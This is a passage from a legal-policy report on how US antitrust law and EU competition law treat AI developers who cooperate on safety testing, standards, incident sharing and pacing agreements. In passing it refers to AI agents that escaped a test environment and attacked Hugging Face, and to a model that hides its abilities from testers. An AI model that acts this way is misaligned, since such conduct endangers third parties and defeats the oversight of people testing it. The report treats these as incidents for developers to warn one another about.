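Fear of lawsuits can also discourage useful standards. An early bill, *HR 4849*, warned that standards bodies might have to cut back their work, at great cost to the government and the economy, unless Congress reduced their exposure to lawsuits. Congress did so in 2004 by extending the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* to them. The act began in 1984 as a law on joint research and was later expanded to cover joint production.

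The Act offers two benefits. First, courts must judge the protected activity under the rule of reason and may not condemn it per se. This protection applies under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, and it requires no filing. Second, a plaintiff who wins recovers actual rather than treble damages, plus interest and legal costs.

The second benefit, the limit on damages, requires notification. Partners in a joint project have 90 days after signing their agreement to tell the Justice Department and the FTC who they are and what the project is for. They must also report later changes in membership. A standards organisation has 90 days from the start of its work to file documents showing its nature and scope. One of the agencies then publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. From then on, the limit applies to new lawsuits about the activity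 in the notification. Publishing the notice does not count as approval, and the agencies can still sue.

For joint research, the Act protects the companies themselves. It covers experiments, testing, and the exchange and analysis of research information. Developers that test one another's models for dangerous capabilities should qualify, as should, probably, those that study security incidents together. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, what they produce outside the project, or what other research they do. A pacing agreement could fall under all of these exclusions, since a promise not to release a model restricts sales and a promise not to train one restricts research. The research exclusion has an exception for restrictions that protect confidential information, but that is not why developers want to pause.

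In the earlier example, two developers test each other's unreleased models and keep both off the market for three weeks. The Act would cover the testing but probably not even this short delay, because it excludes restrictions on members' own sales, including those a project needs. A court could still uphold the delay as an ancillary restraint, but the developers would have to win that argument without the Act's protection and would face treble damages if they lost.

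Standards organisations have to meet stricter procedural conditions. They must write voluntary consensus standards, and their procedures must provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Congress took these conditions from a government circular on standards, and they would have prevented much of what went wrong at ASME and the fire association. International organisations can also qualify, so a global AI body isn't excluded by its reach.

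Protected activity includes interpreting a standard and checking whether products conform to it, which could cover a voluntary certificate for AI models. The exclusions, which are fewer than those for joint research, are price fixing, dividing up markets, and exchanging commercial information that the standards work doesn't require.

The planned Standards Authority would not meet these conditions if its three founders wrote the standards among themselves. It could meet them by admitting other developers, customers and outside experts on fair terms. But if the members also promised one another to release only certified models, a court might decide that the standard was no longer voluntary.

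### Do the member companies share the protection?

Participants in a standards organisation do not share its statutory right to the rule of reason, because the U.S. Code's definition of such an organisation expressly excludes "the parties participating" in it. A company that takes a direct part in unlawful standards work also remains subject to the normal damages rules, including treble damages, if it is in a line of business likely to benefit from that work. The Act makes an exception for people who work full time for the standards organisation, but not for employees whom a member sends to its meetings.

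Suppose Anthropic's engineers help write a release test, and a court later finds that the committee designed it to exclude a competitor. The standards organisation would owe only actual damages if it had notified the government. Anthropic would owe treble damages because it sells models that the test might favour.

A court would probably still use the rule of reason for the members, as most lower courts did for standards long before 2004. Congress didn't change that practice. A note to the 2004 amendments, which PocketLaw reproduces, refers to the "existing standard" for reviewing participants' conduct, regardless of the standard that applies to the organisation. But no statute guarantees the members this treatment, and a judge could treat their conduct as a boycott if it plainly looked like one.

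Treating members more harshly makes sense because Allied, not the fire association, had the motive to keep plastic tubing out of the code. But it means that if AI developers set up a separate organisation, the organisation would be better protected than they would. They could improve their position by splitting the work. A notified research venture could run the joint tests and study incidents, with statutory protection for every partner, while a separate and more open organisation wrote the standards.

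Neither arrangement would cover a pacing agreement, even one that presented a cap on computing power as a technical standard. A drafter might try this because the exclusions for standards organisations don't mention limits on output, but the developers' promise to obey the cap would still be an agreement among the members, whom this part of the Act doesn't protect.

### How FINRA's kind of immunity works

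FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has much more power over its members than an ordinary standards organisation. Firms must join and fund it, and its rules have the force of law. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) quotes Mark Thomas, a supporter of the model, as saying it also needs a government agency able to "direct or veto" the body's actions. Members can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. For FINRA, that agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets.

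The arrangement is based on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, in which Congress gave stock exchanges a large part in policing their own members. A 1938 amendment allowed for similar associations of brokers, and FINRA operates under it. The 1934 Act did not settle how far antitrust law still applied to such bodies, so the courts had to decide.

The first of the important cases was *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), which the exchange lost. Two Texas securities dealers depended on private wires to the exchange's member firms. The Michigan Law Review's *Antitrust Law-Exemptions for Regulated Industries* recounts that the exchange ordered the connections cut, ignored the dealers' requests to restore them, and wouldn't tell them why. Outside a regulated industry, this would have been an ordinary boycott.

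The Supreme Court accepted that an exchange with a duty to police its members needs rules about their dealings with outsiders, but it held that the 1934 Act did not fully exempt exchanges from antitrust law. The exchange had exceeded its authority to regulate itself by refusing the dealers notice and a hearing, so the Court found no justification for what was otherwise an antitrust violation. A later opinion on FindLaw quotes the Court's view that the Act displaces antitrust law "only to the minimum extent necessary".

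In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's system of fixed minimum commissions was immune from antitrust law. Such an arrangement would normally be price fixing and illegal per se, but Congress had given the SEC power over the rates and the SEC had actively reviewed them. An antitrust court that banned fixed rates would have been overruling the SEC.

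The Court built on that reasoning in *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007). Investors had accused investment banks of breaking antitrust law while jointly selling the first public shares of several hundred technology companies. The Court asked whether securities law and the antitrust claim were "clearly incompatible" (Arnold & Porter, 2007). A summary by LexPlug lists the main considerations as the regulator's authority over the conduct, its active use of that authority, and the risk that courts and the regulator would impose conflicting standards. The banks won, but the Congressional Research Service's *“Clear Incompatibility” Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity* explains that merely belonging to a regulated industry is not enough for immunity.

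In *Credit Suisse*, this immunity protected banks from investors' antitrust claims even though the SEC had itself prohibited the sort of conduct the investors complained about. Critics have argued that conduct should be immune only if the regulator has actually allowed it, not merely because the regulator has the power to review it. The Court was more worried that judges and juries would misjudge what the SEC permitted, and that banks would then avoid lawful cooperation too.

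### A FINRA without a regulator

The planned Standards Authority could copy FINRA's committees, fees and disciplinary rules without gaining this immunity. No statute gives an agency authority over the body, so no agency would supervise it or make decisions that an antitrust court could contradict. Similarly, in *Allied Tube*, the Court treated the fire association as a private body because no government had given it official authority, even though its code had become law in much of the country.

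An executive order probably wouldn't be enough to change this. In the securities cases, the courts asked whether one act of Congress had displaced another, and a president can't repeal the Sherman Act. An order could tell an agency to use powers Congress had already given it, but developers would then have to show that those powers covered the agreement in dispute. That would be difficult if the agency's powers concerned securities.

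A statute could make a large difference, even to pacing. If Congress gave a regulator power over the length and size of training runs, and the regulator actively reviewed the limits an industry body set, the developers could argue from *Gordon* that those limits were immune from antitrust law. The same limits would risk per se condemnation if the companies agreed on them privately. The body would still have to stay within its authority and give excluded companies a fair hearing, as the Supreme Court required of the New York Stock Exchange in *Silver*. Congress could also prevent courts from inferring immunity by stating in the statute that antitrust law continues to apply.

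Some lawyers object to the FINRA model itself. Morgan, of the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional, which would make it a poor template for AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the newspaper had earlier published an argument for abolishing such bodies, on the grounds that they are unaccountable private organisations with powers that belong to government. The article still concludes that the model may suit AI, which moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. Closer government supervision would partly answer the complaint about accountability and strengthen the claim to antitrust immunity.

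### The proposed federal regulator

For a time in 2026, the administration seemed as though it might supply the missing regulator. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that officials were considering an independent body to vet the safety of AI models (republished in Claims Journal, 2026). According to the report, the body would answer to the SEC, as FINRA does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it.

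The developers had reason to want a more predictable system. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI had significantly changed another model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these measures excessive. Under the proposed system, AI companies would help set the safety standards, as would Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks.

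The officials had not settled what the body would assess, who would pay for it, or what part the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies, all of which matter for antitrust immunity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public, though both were considering it. Listing does not by itself bring a company's safety tests under securities law, so the SEC would probably have needed new powers from Congress to supervise them.

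The Washington Examiner reported in early September that the proposal was still under consideration. By the end of the month, the draft executive order that Stan describes had stalled, and the developers had turned to a body of their own. The draft may have differed from Bessent's plan in some respects. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, with voluntary reporting of safety incidents. According to Lau and colleagues, other members proposed requiring developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Either bill could impose safety duties directly, but a self-regulatory body would gain immunity only if Congress also put a regulator in charge of it.

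## What other legal cover does the United States already offer?

Until Congress creates a regulator, AI developers who want legal cover can ask the enforcement agencies for an assurance that they won't sue, or use exemptions that Congress wrote for cyberattacks and national emergencies. Agencies can give an assurance about almost any kind of cooperation, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The exemptions also protect against private lawsuits, but each applies only in particular circumstances, and only one could plausibly cover a pacing agreement.

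### Review letters and advisory opinions

A company unsure whether a joint project is legal can describe it to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue over the plan. The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. Both procedures apply only to planned conduct, so developers have to ask before they start. OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, so a letter could cover only their future work.

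The Justice Department's July 2020 letter about Avanci, a patent-licensing company, gives an idea of what the department looks for. A carmaker that installs 5G connections needs the rights to patents that many companies own. Avanci planned a platform that would sell many of these rights in a single licence, which saves much negotiation but also lets the patent owners charge a joint price. The department concluded that the platform was "unlikely to harm competition", according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre. A key safeguard was that each owner could still license its patents separately, so a carmaker that thought the joint price too high could go to the owners one by one.

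Developers could offer a similar safeguard for joint testing if each stayed free to run its own tests and choose its own release dates, but not for a pacing agreement, which is meant to remove that freedom. The department could still announce that it would not sue over a pause, but it would need a reason. An antitrust specialist argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that weighing lost competition against safety is beyond the agencies' remit and expertise, and that the Supreme Court's decision on the engineers arguably forbids it.

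Even a favourable letter commits only the agency that wrote it, so customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Judges may find the agency's reasoning persuasive, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, but they don't have to follow it. The agency can also change its position. In November 2022 ICLE and others urged the agencies to preserve the approach of the Avanci letter, which suggests they didn't think it was secure. The officials in charge also change quickly. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported in April that Omeed Assefi was running the Antitrust Division after Gail Slater had left within a year. By September Stanley Woodward had replaced him.

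Woodward said in mid-September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This seems to have changed soon afterwards. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The regulators can't grant such an exemption, but they can interpret one Congress has already passed, as the FTC did for workers' organising in January 2025.

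### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

Agencies can also issue general guidance, so that companies need not each make a separate request. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a statement saying that companies could share information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk if the sharing was properly designed. The statement was about technical information, such as signs of an attack and measures to stop it. It offers no such assurance to companies that exchange prices, costs, customer details, output figures or strategic plans.

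Most of what OpenAI would want to tell Google about the Hugging Face attack fits this description, including how the agents left their test environment and which weaknesses they exploited. A sentence saying that the model behind the attack would go on sale in November would not fit. The developers could have an engineer write the report and a lawyer remove anything about products before it is sent.

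The statement is still current, and Woodward said in September that the administration was considering whether to update it for AI. An update could usefully cover dangers other than cyberattacks, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers. But the article on Mondaq expresses doubt that the 2014 approach settles any questions about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

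### The withdrawn guidelines on collaboration

The agencies' broadest guidance was their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The general safety zone applied when the partners together had no more than 20% of each market that their project might affect. A second zone, for research, had no market-share limit but required at least three independent rivals with the means and incentive to do similar research. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se.

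AI developers lost only limited protection when these zones disappeared. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly exceed 20% of any market for frontier models. The research zone might have suited their joint tests, if enough other developers could run similar ones. But ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, says in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* that the guidelines expressly left out standard-setting organisations. Restoring the old text unchanged would therefore not help a standards body.

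The same is true of an older safety zone for exchanging information. It came from guidance on health care, though companies in other industries also relied on it. The Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023. According to ITIF, a third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, none could account for more than a quarter of its weight, and it had to be impossible to identify any one company's figures. These conditions work well for a survey of hospital wages but not for a warning about escaped AI agents, which is useless after three months and must tell readers whose agents they are.

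The agencies said they withdrew the 2000 guidelines because the text no longer reflected the case law, its safe harbours had no basis in the antitrust statutes, its methods were out of date, and it did not address technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, then an ordinary member of the FTC, dissented. ICLE thinks the safe harbours did not need a basis in the statutes, because they only told companies which projects the agencies would not spend time on.

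On 23 February 2026 the FTC, under Ferguson, and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into new guidelines. ICLE asked them to restore the 20% zone, raise the limit to 25% for research, and add a safe harbour for sharing intelligence on cyber threats. Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel, went further on AI in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. Abbott wants the agencies to say that they will not ordinarily challenge joint work on safety tests, incident reports and technical standards. A group would lose this protection if it shut out rivals without a technical or investment-based reason, or exchanged sensitive information that the work didn't need. Abbott does not list agreements to slow down among the protected projects.

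The inquiry has produced little so far. In mid-November the specialists who answered the Chamber's question about AI were still asking for guidance, and one of them asked for quicker review letters, so the agencies had probably not yet issued anything they could use.

### The 2015 Act on sharing cyber threats

Congress went further than the agencies in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat or defences against it, or when they help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. They can share this information without going through the government, but must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

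This exemption binds private plaintiffs. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing that follows the Act's rules. The Act's definition of antitrust law, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also includes state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with the federal ones. Developers who stay within the Act therefore need no assurance from the Justice Department.

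The Act covers only threats to computer systems and the information on them. It should cover an account of how AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a joint investigation of that attack, and details of security holes that a model finds in a power company's software. It probably also covers a test of whether a model can break into networks, if the test's purpose is to prevent such an attack. But it doesn't cover a warning that a model can help someone make a pathogen, because that doesn't concern computer security. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees some merit in the argument that the existing wording already covers relevant research by AI developers, but still recommends that Congress mention AI expressly.

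The Act also explicitly does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts, or the exchange of information about future competitive plans. A pacing agreement and a joint decision to refuse uncertified models both consist largely of such plans.

Congress has also had trouble keeping the Act in force. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days before the President signed a renewal on 3 February that ran to the end of September (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed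 a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. At the start of November the Senate had not begun to debate its own version (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

The February renewal applied retroactively from the first expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That helped companies that had kept sharing, but they couldn't have known in October 2025 that the renewal would be retroactive. A security executive quoted in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026) says some organisations stopped sharing altogether until they were sure they were protected. An AI standards body that ran an incident-reporting scheme under the Act would need a plan for the next lapse. The 2014 statement would still set out the agencies'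 views, but plaintiffs could sue over anything members shared during the lapse.

### Voluntary agreements for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets competitors cooperate under close government supervision when national defence requires it. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out a long procedure, of which these are the main steps:

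1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. The President can then delegate the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed, and who needs the Attorney General's approval before consulting the industry.
2. The official issues public rules for making and carrying out agreements, again with the Attorney General's approval.
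3. The companies negotiate at meetings that the official chairs and that representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC attend. The official announces each meeting at least a week ahead, has a verbatim transcript made, and admits interested outsiders unless the subject is confidential.
4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General finds in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that the government could not reasonably achieve it without any agreement.

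Companies that follow the procedure have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims, including private lawsuits and claims under similar state laws. They have to prove that their conduct fell within the agreement and that the government actively supervised it. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. An agreement lasts five years unless the government renews it. The government can also change or end it at any time, and the protection stops for anything the companies do afterwards.

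The FTC gives the example of an agreement under which shipping companies make vessels and services available to the Defense Department in a military emergency. The government also used section 708 during the pandemic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting with makers and distributors of medical supplies in May 2020, and their agreement took effect in August. Even three months, which is fast for a government procedure, is slow for a developer that has just lost control of a model. If an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure, the President can skip some of the early consultations by personally deciding that a specific agreement is necessary.

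An agreement under section 708 could cover any of the five kinds of cooperation, as long as the government can connect it to national defence. That is fairly easy for shared warnings and joint tests of models that can attack infrastructure, but harder for a pacing agreement. The FTC describes the section as a way to solve problems of production and distribution, and the section's title refers to expanding production, which a pause would reduce. But the operative text requires only that an agreement "help provide for the national defense", and the government could argue that a pause does so if it stops companies from building models they can't control. The Attorney General would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as Amodei's embedded evaluators, would not be enough.

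The defence also covers steps that companies take while developing an agreement, provided that the President has initiated it. Developers could therefore discuss limits on training with legal protection before anyone approved those limits. This protection comes close to the narrower version of the waiver that commentators attributed to Amodei. It would not require a new act of Congress, but the President would have to want the talks to happen, and developers would have to accept official transcripts of them. The participants would also have to represent the industry reasonably well, so the three founders of the planned standards body couldn't simply bring their own draft and sign it.

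### Exemptions for pandemics and oil emergencies

In the *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2006), Congress adapted the same idea to epidemics and biological attacks. It allowed the health secretary to bring together companies that develop vaccines, drugs and other products against these dangers. The companies do not break antitrust law by taking part in these meetings. If they reach a written agreement, the Attorney General consults the FTC's chairman and decides within 15 business days, or 25 at most, whether to exempt it. The Attorney General may grant the exemption only if any substantial harm to competition is reasonably necessary to make the product available.

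This law doesn't cover AI, except perhaps where developers help to make a vaccine, but someone drafting an AI exemption could copy much of it. It protects meetings automatically and agreements only after review, and it sets a deadline for that review. The health secretary's meetings are meant to get more of a product to the public sooner, and officials can judge an agreement by whether it does that. An agreement to release AI models later would have a different purpose, and officials would have no similar test for it.

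In the 1970s Congress allowed American oil companies to join an international programme for sharing oil in a supply crisis. The U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements* sets out procedures that are the only way for them to make voluntary agreements for that programme and receive antitrust immunity for them. American law can therefore protect companies that work within an international scheme, though this immunity is only from American antitrust law.

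### Why official encouragement is not enough

Companies can break the law even when senior officials know what they are doing and approve of it, though companies sometimes assume otherwise. A group of oil companies argued in the 1930s that such approval protected them. A glut of petrol was driving down prices in the Midwest, and the large companies agreed to buy surplus petrol from small refiners to keep it off the open market. A 1933 recovery law offered antitrust immunity to industries whose plans the government formally approved. Officials knew about the purchases, and the companies said that officials had encouraged the purchases, but the companies never obtained formal approval. They also kept buying after the Supreme Court struck down the central part of the law in 1935.

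In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court restored the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals. It said they would have had no immunity even if government employees had known of the buying programmes and "winked at them or tacitly approved them". Congress had set one way to obtain immunity, and the companies had not used it. The rule makes sense, because otherwise a sympathetic official could informally exempt companies from the Sherman Act.

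The White House accord of September 2026 gives its signatories no antitrust protection under this rule. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press describes it as a voluntary promise of self-policing that covers internal controls and outside audits. Each company can keep most of that promise without consulting the others, so the accord itself creates little antitrust risk. But suppose the signatories met to carry it out and agreed that none of them would release a model until all of their auditors were satisfied. The President's signature on the accord would not protect that agreement, because it is not one of the steps required by section 708 or any other exemption.

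Official support would still have some practical value. The Justice Department would be embarrassed to prosecute companies for something the President had publicly praised, and a judge might accept the accord as evidence of good faith. But private plaintiffs have four years to sue and prosecutors have five to bring criminal charges, so a case over conduct in late 2026 could be brought after the present administration leaves office. The government also sued the carmakers over their joint work on exhaust pollution after officials had encouraged it.

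A government order protects companies more firmly than government encouragement does. The Defense Production Act shields companies from damages and penalties for anything they do to comply with an order under that Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But before ordering developers to delay a model, the government would need to show that the Act allowed such an order.

### What each instrument can cover

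In the table, "yes" means an instrument can cover that kind of cooperation if the companies meet its conditions, not that officials are likely to approve it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Threat and incident information | Joint testing and research | Voluntary standard | Certification that decides release | Pacing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review letter or advisory opinion | The agency that issues it, until it changes its mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, with fair access for rivals | In theory, but unlikely |
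| 2014 statement | The two agencies, at most | Cyber threats only | No | No | No | No |
| 2000 guidelines | Nobody since December 2024 | Formerly, for small groups | Formerly, if enough rivals remained | No | No | No |
| 2015 Act, in force to 11 December 2026 | Agencies, states and private plaintiffs | Cyber threats only | Only work against cyber threats | No | No | No |
| Section 708 agreement | Agencies, states and private plaintiffs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if defence requires it | Arguable |
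| Pandemic exemption | Agencies and private plaintiffs | Medical products only | Medical products only | No | No | No |
| White House accord | Nobody | No | No | No | No | No |

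## How does EU competition law judge an agreement among rivals?

Article 101(1) of the EU treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) excuses some that improve products or promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the gain. Section 1 of the Sherman Act has no such written excuse, so AI developers could make arguments in Europe that the US Supreme Court rejected when the engineers made them. But the developers would have to prove those arguments, and they would probably fail to do so for a general pacing agreement.

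### Agreements, concerted practices and decisions

Article 101 applies to "undertakings", meaning companies and anyone else engaged in economic activity. It covers their agreements, written or not, if these may affect trade between EU countries. It also covers concerted practices, in which competitors knowingly cooperate without agreeing on terms, so that none has to guess what the others will do.

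A concerted practice can begin before anyone signs an agreement. In September 1997 Europe's washing-machine makers signed an agreement to stop selling their least efficient models. They had felt obliged to follow its spirit since 1996, while they were still negotiating it, and several had already reduced or stopped production of those models. The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) treated this early conduct as an agreement or at least a concerted practice. AI developers who delayed their models while still drafting a pacing agreement could be treated the same way.

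Article 101 also covers decisions by associations of undertakings, which matters most to a standards body. The International Skating Union organises skating competitions and required skaters to compete only in events it had authorised. *EU Competition Law after the Grand Chamber’s December 2023* (2024) recounts that the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that these rules were decisions of an association and that they restricted competition. An association of AI developers could likewise infringe Article 101 by adopting a rule about which models its members may release. Calling the rule a recommendation might not help, because the EU courts look at whether an association meant to coordinate what its members do.

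### Restrictions by object and by effect

An agreement can break Article 101 through its object or its effect. A restriction by object, such as price fixing, is harmful enough by nature that the Commission does not have to prove its effects. For other agreements, the Commission has to compare the market with what it would have been without the agreement, which takes much more evidence.

Judges decide whether a restriction belongs in the first group by looking at its terms, its aims, and its economic and legal context. A restriction can belong there even if it has a respectable aim. Irish beef processors agreed to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed in business paying the others to leave. They said the industry had too many plants to survive. In 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the arrangement restricted competition by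 object even if the companies also wanted to rescue their industry.

The wording of Article 101 makes a pacing agreement look vulnerable too. Its examples of forbidden agreements include those that limit or control production, technical development or investment. A cap on the computing power used in training could limit all three. An agreement doesn't become a restriction by object just because it resembles an example in the treaty, but a case about diesel cars shows how the Commission may read "technical development".

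### The carmakers who agreed not to clean too well

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which carmakers can remove by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more fluid can make the exhaust cleaner, but the driver then has to refill more often or the car needs a bigger tank. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. On 25 June 2009 they agreed to use small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres and, for most manufacturers, hold 8 to 10 litres.

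Those figures imply that a car uses about a litre of AdBlue every 1,000 kilometres. The companies knew that using more AdBlue could, in some real driving conditions, clean a car's exhaust better than the law required. According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), they signalled to one another that they would not try to exceed the legal standards. Their agreement about tanks therefore also indirectly concerned pollution.

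In the Commission's view, a carmaker that doesn't know whether a rival is about to offer a cleaner car has a reason to improve its own. By agreeing on tanks and exchanging sensitive information, the three companies removed that uncertainty and so limited technical development and their customers' choice. According to its announcement, reproduced in EACCNY's *Antitrust*, the Commission classified this as a restriction by object.

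The companies never introduced the uniform tanks. Their tanks remained much larger than the ones they had discussed, and in October 2014 they admitted to one another that they couldn't agree on a single size. Smaller tanks would also have had advantages, since a lighter car burns less fuel. The Commission still found that the companies had broken competition law, and it did not need to decide whether any of their cars had broken the EU's emission limits.

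In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen €502,362,000 and BMW €372,827,000. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. All three received a 20% reduction because the Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. A later cartel of this kind could hardly claim a reduction for the same reason.

The case has some limits as a precedent. The carmakers admitted their part and settled, which reduced their fines by a further 10%, so they did not contest the Commission's theory. The Commission also investigated their cooperation on particle filters for petrol cars but dropped that charge for lack of evidence. Still, the case ended in a finding of infringement, unlike the 1969 American case against carmakers.

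The theory fits a pacing agreement closely, because a pause is meant to remove this kind of uncertainty about rivals. A promise that no member will do more safety testing than a common standard requires would be even closer to what the carmakers did.

### What the carmakers could still do together

Because the case was unusual, the head of the Commission's competition department also told the companies which parts of their cooperation it saw no reason to investigate further. His letter, *Case AT.40178* (European Commission, 2021), lists eight such parts and gives reasons that an AI standards body could use as a checklist.

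The carmakers could develop software together to control the dose of AdBlue, because each entered its own data for each model. They could write joint specifications for parts, because these set a minimum and each company remained free to demand more. They could also concentrate their joint research on liquid systems, because each could still develop and sell other technologies. A standard tank opening raised no concern either, because it let drivers use any bottle or pump and did not make the exhaust dirtier.

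Under the letter, the companies could also discuss quality standards for the fluid, warnings to drivers that the tank was running low, and where drivers would refill. For that last topic, they could share data on expected demand only in anonymous, combined form. They could agree on a common position towards future legislation, as long as they did not use the talks to coordinate their conduct in the market.

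AI developers could follow the same pattern by writing shared testing software and running it on their own models, or by agreeing on a minimum safety test, with each free to do more. A common format for incident reports should raise few competition concerns, much like the tank opening. However, the letter gives the views of the Commission's staff and is not a formal decision, so nobody can rely on it as they could on a judgment.

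### The washing machines and the four conditions

A restriction of competition, even one by object, is lawful in the EU if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3):

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies do not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

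The washing-machine agreement met these conditions. Its members made over 90% of the machines sold in Europe. EU labels graded machines by energy use from A (best) to G, and they agreed to stop making and importing the four worst classes, with exceptions for some small or slow-spinning models. The agreement would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models on the market in 1995, although those classes made up only about a tenth of the machines sold in 1997. It would also raise prices. The manufacturers' figures suggested increases of 1–2% in northern Europe but 8–14% in southern Europe and Britain, where people bought more of the inefficient machines.

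The European Commission held that the sales ban restricted competition by object, because the manufacturers had competed on energy use and buyers would lose choices. It did not object to an industry-wide efficiency target without individual quotas, or to an independent notary collecting each company's sales figures and releasing only the totals.

It then counted the benefits, starting with those to buyers. Machines lasted 12 years on average, and the buyer of a better one would recover its higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they used it and what they paid for power.

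The Commission also counted benefits to everyone else. The trade association, CECED, forecast that lower electricity use would by 2010 prevent 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 17,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and 6,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide. The Commission valued each tonne avoided at €41–61 for carbon dioxide, €4,000–7,000 for sulphur dioxide and €3,000–5,000 for nitrous oxide. At those values, the total benefit is roughly €230 million to €360 million. On what it called reasonable assumptions, the Commission concluded that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It added that these benefits would have given consumers a fair share even if the buyers had saved nothing.

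The Commission considered milder alternatives to the ban. An information campaign would not work, because buyers ignore the pollution they cause to others. Under an industry-wide average target, large retailers could use their bargaining power to concentrate their orders on cheap, inefficient models. Manufacturers could still compete on price, brand and features despite the ban, and companies outside the agreement could still sell whatever they liked.

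The worry about retailers resembles the developers' argument that a company can't hold back alone because its customers will switch to a competitor. The Commission accepted that argument for washing machines. But the manufacturers withdrew only their worst machines, whereas a pacing agreement would keep the best AI models off the market.

### Companies now judge for themselves

The manufacturers had asked for an exemption in October 1997, and the Commission granted it in January 2000, according to EESC (2004). The decision's printed date of 1999 must be an error, because the decision cites a regulation from June of that year. The exemption ran from the date of the request to the end of 2001, so more than half of it had passed by the time the Commission granted it.

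The EU abolished this system partly to end such delays. European Commission (2000) proposed that national authorities and courts should also be able to apply the whole of Article 101, and the reform took effect in May 2004. Since then, an agreement that meets the four conditions has been lawful without anyone's approval. Companies assess for themselves whether it does, with help from the Commission's guidelines and block exemptions, which cover whole categories of agreement. If somebody challenges the agreement, the companies have to prove that it meets the conditions.

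This makes fast cooperation easier, because two developers that discover a dangerous weakness can start investigating it together the next day. It is less helpful for a pacing agreement, whose members might wait years to learn whether a court agreed with their estimate of the benefits.

### Rules that serve a public aim

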